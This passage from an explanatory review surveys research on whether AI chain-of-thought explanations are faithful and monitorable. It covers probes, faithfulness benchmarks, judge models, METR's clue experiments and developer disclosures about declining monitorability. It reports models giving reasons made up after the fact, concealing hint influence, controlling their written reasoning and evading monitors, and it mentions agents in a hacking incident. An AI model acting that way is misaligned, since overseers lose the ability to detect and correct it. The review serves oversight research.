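Most of those aids help a reader judge whether an answer is right, but not whether the model settled on it before writing its reasons. Planted cues and reversed questions can reveal post-hoc justification as a pattern across many answers, but an overseer usually has only one explanation to judge. Researchers have tried two kinds of automated test for this situation. Some examine the model's internal activity, and others score the explanation's text.

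### Reading the model's internal activity

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each of the numbers that make up this activity, **h**, by a weight and adds up the results:

score = **w** · **h** + *b*

Researchers start with examples already labeled, for example, "the hint changed this answer" or "the hint made no difference". They choose the probe's weights **w** and constant *b* to best separate the two groups, then test the probe on new questions. Training the probe doesn't change the model.

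In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) used a more flexible probe to detect motivated reasoning. They gave three small models multiple-choice questions without a hint, then repeated each question with a hint towards each option in turn. The hint was an expert's opinion, a tag marking one option as correct, or an earlier reply in the model's name that gave an answer. They labelled the examples by comparing the model's answers with and without the hint.

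| Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Another option | The hinted option | Motivated |
| The hinted option | The hinted option | Aligned |
| Another option | The same other option | Resistant |

Someone who sees only the second answer can recognise a resistant case immediately but can't distinguish a motivated case from an aligned one. To make the test harder, Mirtaheri and Belkin left out responses that openly mentioned the expert or the tag.

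One set of probes, applied just before the models began to reason, scored 65% to 82% at distinguishing motivated cases from all others. These scores are on the ranking measure that Cox and colleagues used, where guessing gives 50%.

For comparison, GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, read the prompt, the chain of thought and the answer, then judged whether the hint was responsible for the answer. The early probes, applied before the models had written any reasoning, were about as good as GPT-5-nano at telling motivated cases from aligned ones. Probes applied at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano, by a clear margin for the Qwen and Gemma models and a smaller one for Llama.

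In one example, Qwen3-8B chose option A for a science question but switched to B when a tag marked B as correct. Its reasoning defended B without mentioning the tag. GPT-5-nano judged that the tag had not affected the answer, but the probe correctly gave the response a high score of 0.954.

The comparison favours the probes because they were trained on many labelled examples of the same model responding to the same kind of hint, whereas GPT-5-nano was given only written instructions. A stronger language model, or one given examples, might have done better.

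Mirtaheri and Belkin also report no test of whether a probe trained on one kind of hint can detect another, and they leave open whether their results extend to subtler influences or other tasks. These gaps matter because an overseer rarely knows which hidden cue to look for. An overseer who did know the cue could remove it and ask the question again, which is how the researchers produced their labels.

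It is also unclear what the probes detect. In a motivated case, the model would have chosen a different option without the hint, so a probe might succeed by detecting that the model represents the hinted option as wrong. Such a probe would still be useful for catching hints, but it might miss a bias that changes which option the model represents as right.

### Scoring a single explanation

Researchers need examples of faithful and unfaithful reasoning to check tests that score the text. For FaithCoT-Bench, Shen and colleagues had two experts label over 1,000 chains of thought from four models, on logic, mathematics, biology and general facts. The experts looked for signs of post-hoc reasoning and for steps with no real connection to the question or answer. They worked separately, then discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they could not settle.

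The experts labeled the reasoning unfaithful for 204 of 393 wrong answers (52%) and 185 of 790 right ones (23%). A perfect test of faithfulness would therefore miss almost half of the wrong answers, because the experts considered the reasoning given for them faithful.

Shen and colleagues then compared eleven methods, including random guessing. They scored each by F1, which combines the share of unfaithful chains that the method flags with the share of flagged chains that are unfaithful. A perfect score is 100. The table shows four of the methods, with each method's score averaged across the four subjects.

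| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 40 | 40 | 26 | 23 |
| Cutting the reasoning short | 51 | 40 | 27 | 46 |
| Adding a mistake | 57 | 47 | 35 | 40 |
| Asking a model to judge the whole chain | 74 | 71 | 57 | 47 |

The model judge did best overall, though its scores were much lower for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini. Shen and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more deceptively plausible explanations. But F1 also falls when unfaithful chains are rarer, as they were for these two models. A method that catches 80% of unfaithful chains and wrongly flags 20% of faithful ones has an F1 of 73 if a third of the chains are unfaithful, but 55 if 15% are. The scores for random guessing fall for the same reason.

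A more serious problem is that the experts could see only the text. Their close agreement shows that they applied the same criteria, but those criteria may not identify what produced the answer. The most common sign of unfaithfulness was a skipped step, and people skip steps in honest explanations too. A model judge that looks for similar signs could agree with the experts and share their mistakes. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) warns that human judgements of faithfulness may be unsound for this reason. Shen and colleagues plan to check whether the signs match the model's decision process.

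### Checking the tests against known answers

In *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) built tasks in which the output reveals which intermediate calculations must have produced it, so they did not have to rely on readers' impressions. Similarly, when a pupil adds 36 and 59 and gets 85, the answer strongly suggests a forgotten carry, so an explanation that describes carrying the one would be unfaithful, however convincing it sounded.

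The BonaFide benchmark contains 3,066 labelled chains of thought from ten models on 13 tasks. Most of the existing tests tried on it did little better than chance. Many heavily favoured one verdict, and they did worse on longer chains. The best test of whole chains scored 70% on the same scale as the probes, where guessing gives 50%. A different test was best at judging individual steps, with 59%. Neither did well at the other's task, and both needed a lot of computation.

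This is the best evidence so far about how well these tests work, and it is discouraging. It also makes earlier percentages harder to interpret, because a test can produce a precise-looking rate of unfaithfulness without actually measuring unfaithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* points out that known answers of this kind depend on specially constructed tasks, so the results may not carry over to other tasks. A test that fails on BonaFide could still be useful for something else, but its users would need separate evidence of that.

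Researchers also disagree about what the tests should count as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a chain of thought that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since no short text can describe everything a model computes. In some models, more than half of the chains that omitted a hint passed other faithfulness tests. This shows that the tests measure different things, but it is weak evidence that the chains were faithful, because the other tests may be little better than guessing. An omission also matters more when the missing factor decided the answer, as position did for some of the stocking shoppers.

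In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) use a newer test to check whether each step of a model's explanation depends on the earlier steps needed to justify it. They identify those earlier steps, then measure how much the model's prediction of the step depends on them (D₂) and on any other earlier steps (D₁). The unfaithful share is D₁/(D₁ + D₂). The share is high if, for example, a model's fifth step follows logically from its second but depends mainly on an unrelated remark in its fourth.

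The score rose as intended when the researchers introduced hidden dependence. But it was only weakly and inconsistently related to whether answers were right, so it would be a poor way to find wrong ones. It also measures only how the written steps influence each other, so it could miss cases where a model took its answer straight from a hint in the question and ignored its own reasoning.

### When the judge makes up its reasons

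Several of these methods use a language model as the judge, and the judge's explanation of its verdict can be post-hoc as well. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested this by asking models to choose between two summaries of a document, one by a language model and one by an older kind of program that copies out key sentences. The summaries stayed the same, but the labels changed:

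- no labels
- correct labels
- swapped labels
- an impressive-looking badge that carried no information
- swapped labels, followed by the correct ones

A judge that relies only on the text should give the same ranking and similar reasons when the labels are swapped. When the verdict stayed the same after a swap, the researchers also checked whether the explanation had changed to suit the new labels. An overseer who checked only the verdicts would miss such a change.

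Tapwal and colleagues found that labels and badges substantially affected the judges' decisions and explanations. They got more consistent results by making the judge commit to its evidence first:

1. The judge writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, citing passages from the document.
2. The system locks the notes so that the judge cannot revise them.
3. The judge scores each summary using only the notes.
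4. The system combines the scores into a ranking.

This makes it harder to choose a winner and then find reasons for it. It does not guarantee a faithful explanation, because a label that the judge sees at the start could influence the notes. Even a judge that is consistent and ignores every label could misreport why it preferred one summary.

### Can a monitor use the reasoning?

An overseer may care less about whether a chain of thought is faithful than about whether it helps to catch bad behaviour. *Monitorability* is how well an observer can detect or predict what a model does by reading its chain of thought. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that evidence of faithfulness does not establish monitorability, or vice versa. Faithfulness depends on how the text relates to the model's computation,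 while monitorability also depends on who is reading.

The first case study used 200 tasks in which a model looked for security flaws in code. Removing a direction in DeepSeek-14B's internal activity that was associated with identifying a flaw changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This is some evidence that the reasoning reflected what drove the verdict, though the difference was just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.051).

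Three OpenAI models then acted as a jury. They received the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and the reference answer, and labelled each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury's label matched the human label for 42% of DeepSeek-14B's analyses, while labelling every analysis correct would have matched 53%. Across the responses it judged from three models, the jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

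In one of its mistakes, the jury unanimously accepted a well-argued but false claim that a program reserved too little memory for two copies of a piece of text, even though the jury had the reference answer. The model argued that if the text had a null character, which marks where text ends, in the middle, the program would measure only up to that character but copy past it. In fact, the copying also stops there, so the copies fit.

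The second case study had the opposite result. A monitor identified which answers had changed after a hint from an authority, but seven kinds of internal analysis did not isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. The monitor may not have needed to use the reasoning, because a rule based only on the final answer did equally well.

Neither case is a clean demonstration. The first has only partial evidence of faithfulness, and the jury had to judge whether an analysis was right, which is harder than noticing an openly stated bad intention. In the second, faithfulness is unknown. But the basic argument does not depend on these cases, because a model can faithfully report an error that the monitor fails to recognise, and an unfaithful explanation can still contain enough clues for the monitor to catch the model.

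### Informative without being faithful

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) makes the strongest case for relying on a chain of thought that isn't fully faithful. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, treats the chain of thought as working material, much as Levy and colleagues do. But it argues that if a model needs the chain of thought to do a task, some trace of the work should appear there.

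METR gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B mathematics problems they had failed in all ten attempts, together with a clue to the answer, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. Some clues stated the answer, and others took work to decipher. One of these was an email about a donkey that eats 3 inches of a piece of pasta and leaves 8, followed by a reply saying that the target answer is 4 more than the original length. The model had to work out that the pasta was 11 inches long and the answer was 15.

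Among 21,272 responses with clues too hard for the models to use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which a model may have neither shown the main steps nor mentioned the clue. This is a looser standard than faithfulness usually requires. In METR's example, a model pretends that a calculation came to it in a dream but writes the calculation out, so a reader can still see the work.

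METR then gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. o3 detected 99.3% of the responses that had used a clue and correctly identified 96.2% of those that had not. Even when the clues were so easy that the models did not need to reason about them, o3 detected about 99% of the responses that had used one.

These results are impressive, but the task may have been easier than real monitoring. The responses that used clues were all to problems the model could not solve, while the others were to problems it had solved at least once. So the detector could do well partly by picking out responses whose written work never solved the problem. An overseer has no such sign when a model gives biased advice or makes a doubtful moral judgement. METR also acknowledges that the unusual prompt it used to make the models rely on the clues could have made them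 mention the clues more often.

False alarms would be a larger problem if the behaviour were rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 responses use a clue. At METR's rates, the detector would flag about 99 of them but also about 376 of the others, so only about one flag in five would be correct.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) seems to conflict with METR's result. The study estimated when each of nine models had internally reached the correct answer and compared this with when the answer appeared in the text. The two matched at only 61.9% of steps, and the match tended to be worse where written reasoning improved accuracy most. But a model can need its written steps and still work out the answer shortly before stating it. The text may therefore still contain useful information, even though the result shows it is a poor guide to when the model reached its answer.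 The method tracks only the correct answer, so it cannot show when a model settled on a wrong one.

The most important condition in METR's argument is that the model needs to write out its reasoning. As models learn to do more reasoning without writing it out, fewer tasks will meet this condition.

### What developers report

This already seems to be happening with OpenAI's newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, describes the company's safety tests of the model. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. According to *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, which also quotes the card, this means Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information when the model misbehaves. Davies and Bearman (2026) report in *Transparency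 Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that, according to OpenAI, Astra can complete a much wider range of tasks without any chain of thought.

A model can be harder to monitor without behaving worse. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security and safety restrictions. OpenAI also says that its concern about Astra evading monitors rests largely on tests that instructed the model to do so, and that it has seen no evidence of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text. But overseers who see less of a model's reasoning have less evidence for such reassurances. OpenAI revised the system card on 9 September to stress that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable.

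Davies and Bearman write that Anthropic has raised similar concerns, particularly about its most powerful Mythos models. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was slightly better than an earlier version at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. A model would probably need this ability to hide its reasoning deliberately, though having it does not make the reasoning unfaithful. Meanwhile, Anthropic's scores for unfaithful thinking have improved in its more powerful models. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than past models but still considered its reasoning legible and informative.

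These reports are hard to compare because each company uses its own tests. Davies and Bearman therefore proposed five things every developer should disclose, and checked what the three companies had published by mid-October 2026. They gave all three companies the same rating on each item.

| Proposed disclosure | What it would show | Rating for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Access to raw reasoning and relevant design details for qualified outsiders | Whether the model still needs written reasoning for complex tasks | Partial |
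| A legibility score | Whether people can follow the text | Partial |
| Results from several kinds of faithfulness test | Whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning | Partial |
| The share of harmful behaviour that the monitor misses | Whether monitoring works | Partial |
| How much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with actions alone | Whether the reasoning adds anything | Full |

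Companies with identical ratings still differ in what they disclose. For example, none reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, but Anthropic and OpenAI publish some faithfulness results, while Google DeepMind does not do so systematically in its safety reports. Outsiders cannot repeat most of the tests without the raw reasoning, so they have to take even a full disclosure largely on trust.

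The last two disclosures currently deserve more weight than the faithfulness scores. A developer can test a monitor on cases where the developer already knows what the model did, and count how many the monitor catches. BonaFide suggests that many faithfulness tests cannot yet give such a clear result, so a developer could report a better score even though the model's reasoning had become no more faithful.

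A monitor must also be running to catch anything. In 2026, OpenAI's agents were involved in a hacking incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI said its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the activity, but the system was not running at the time.
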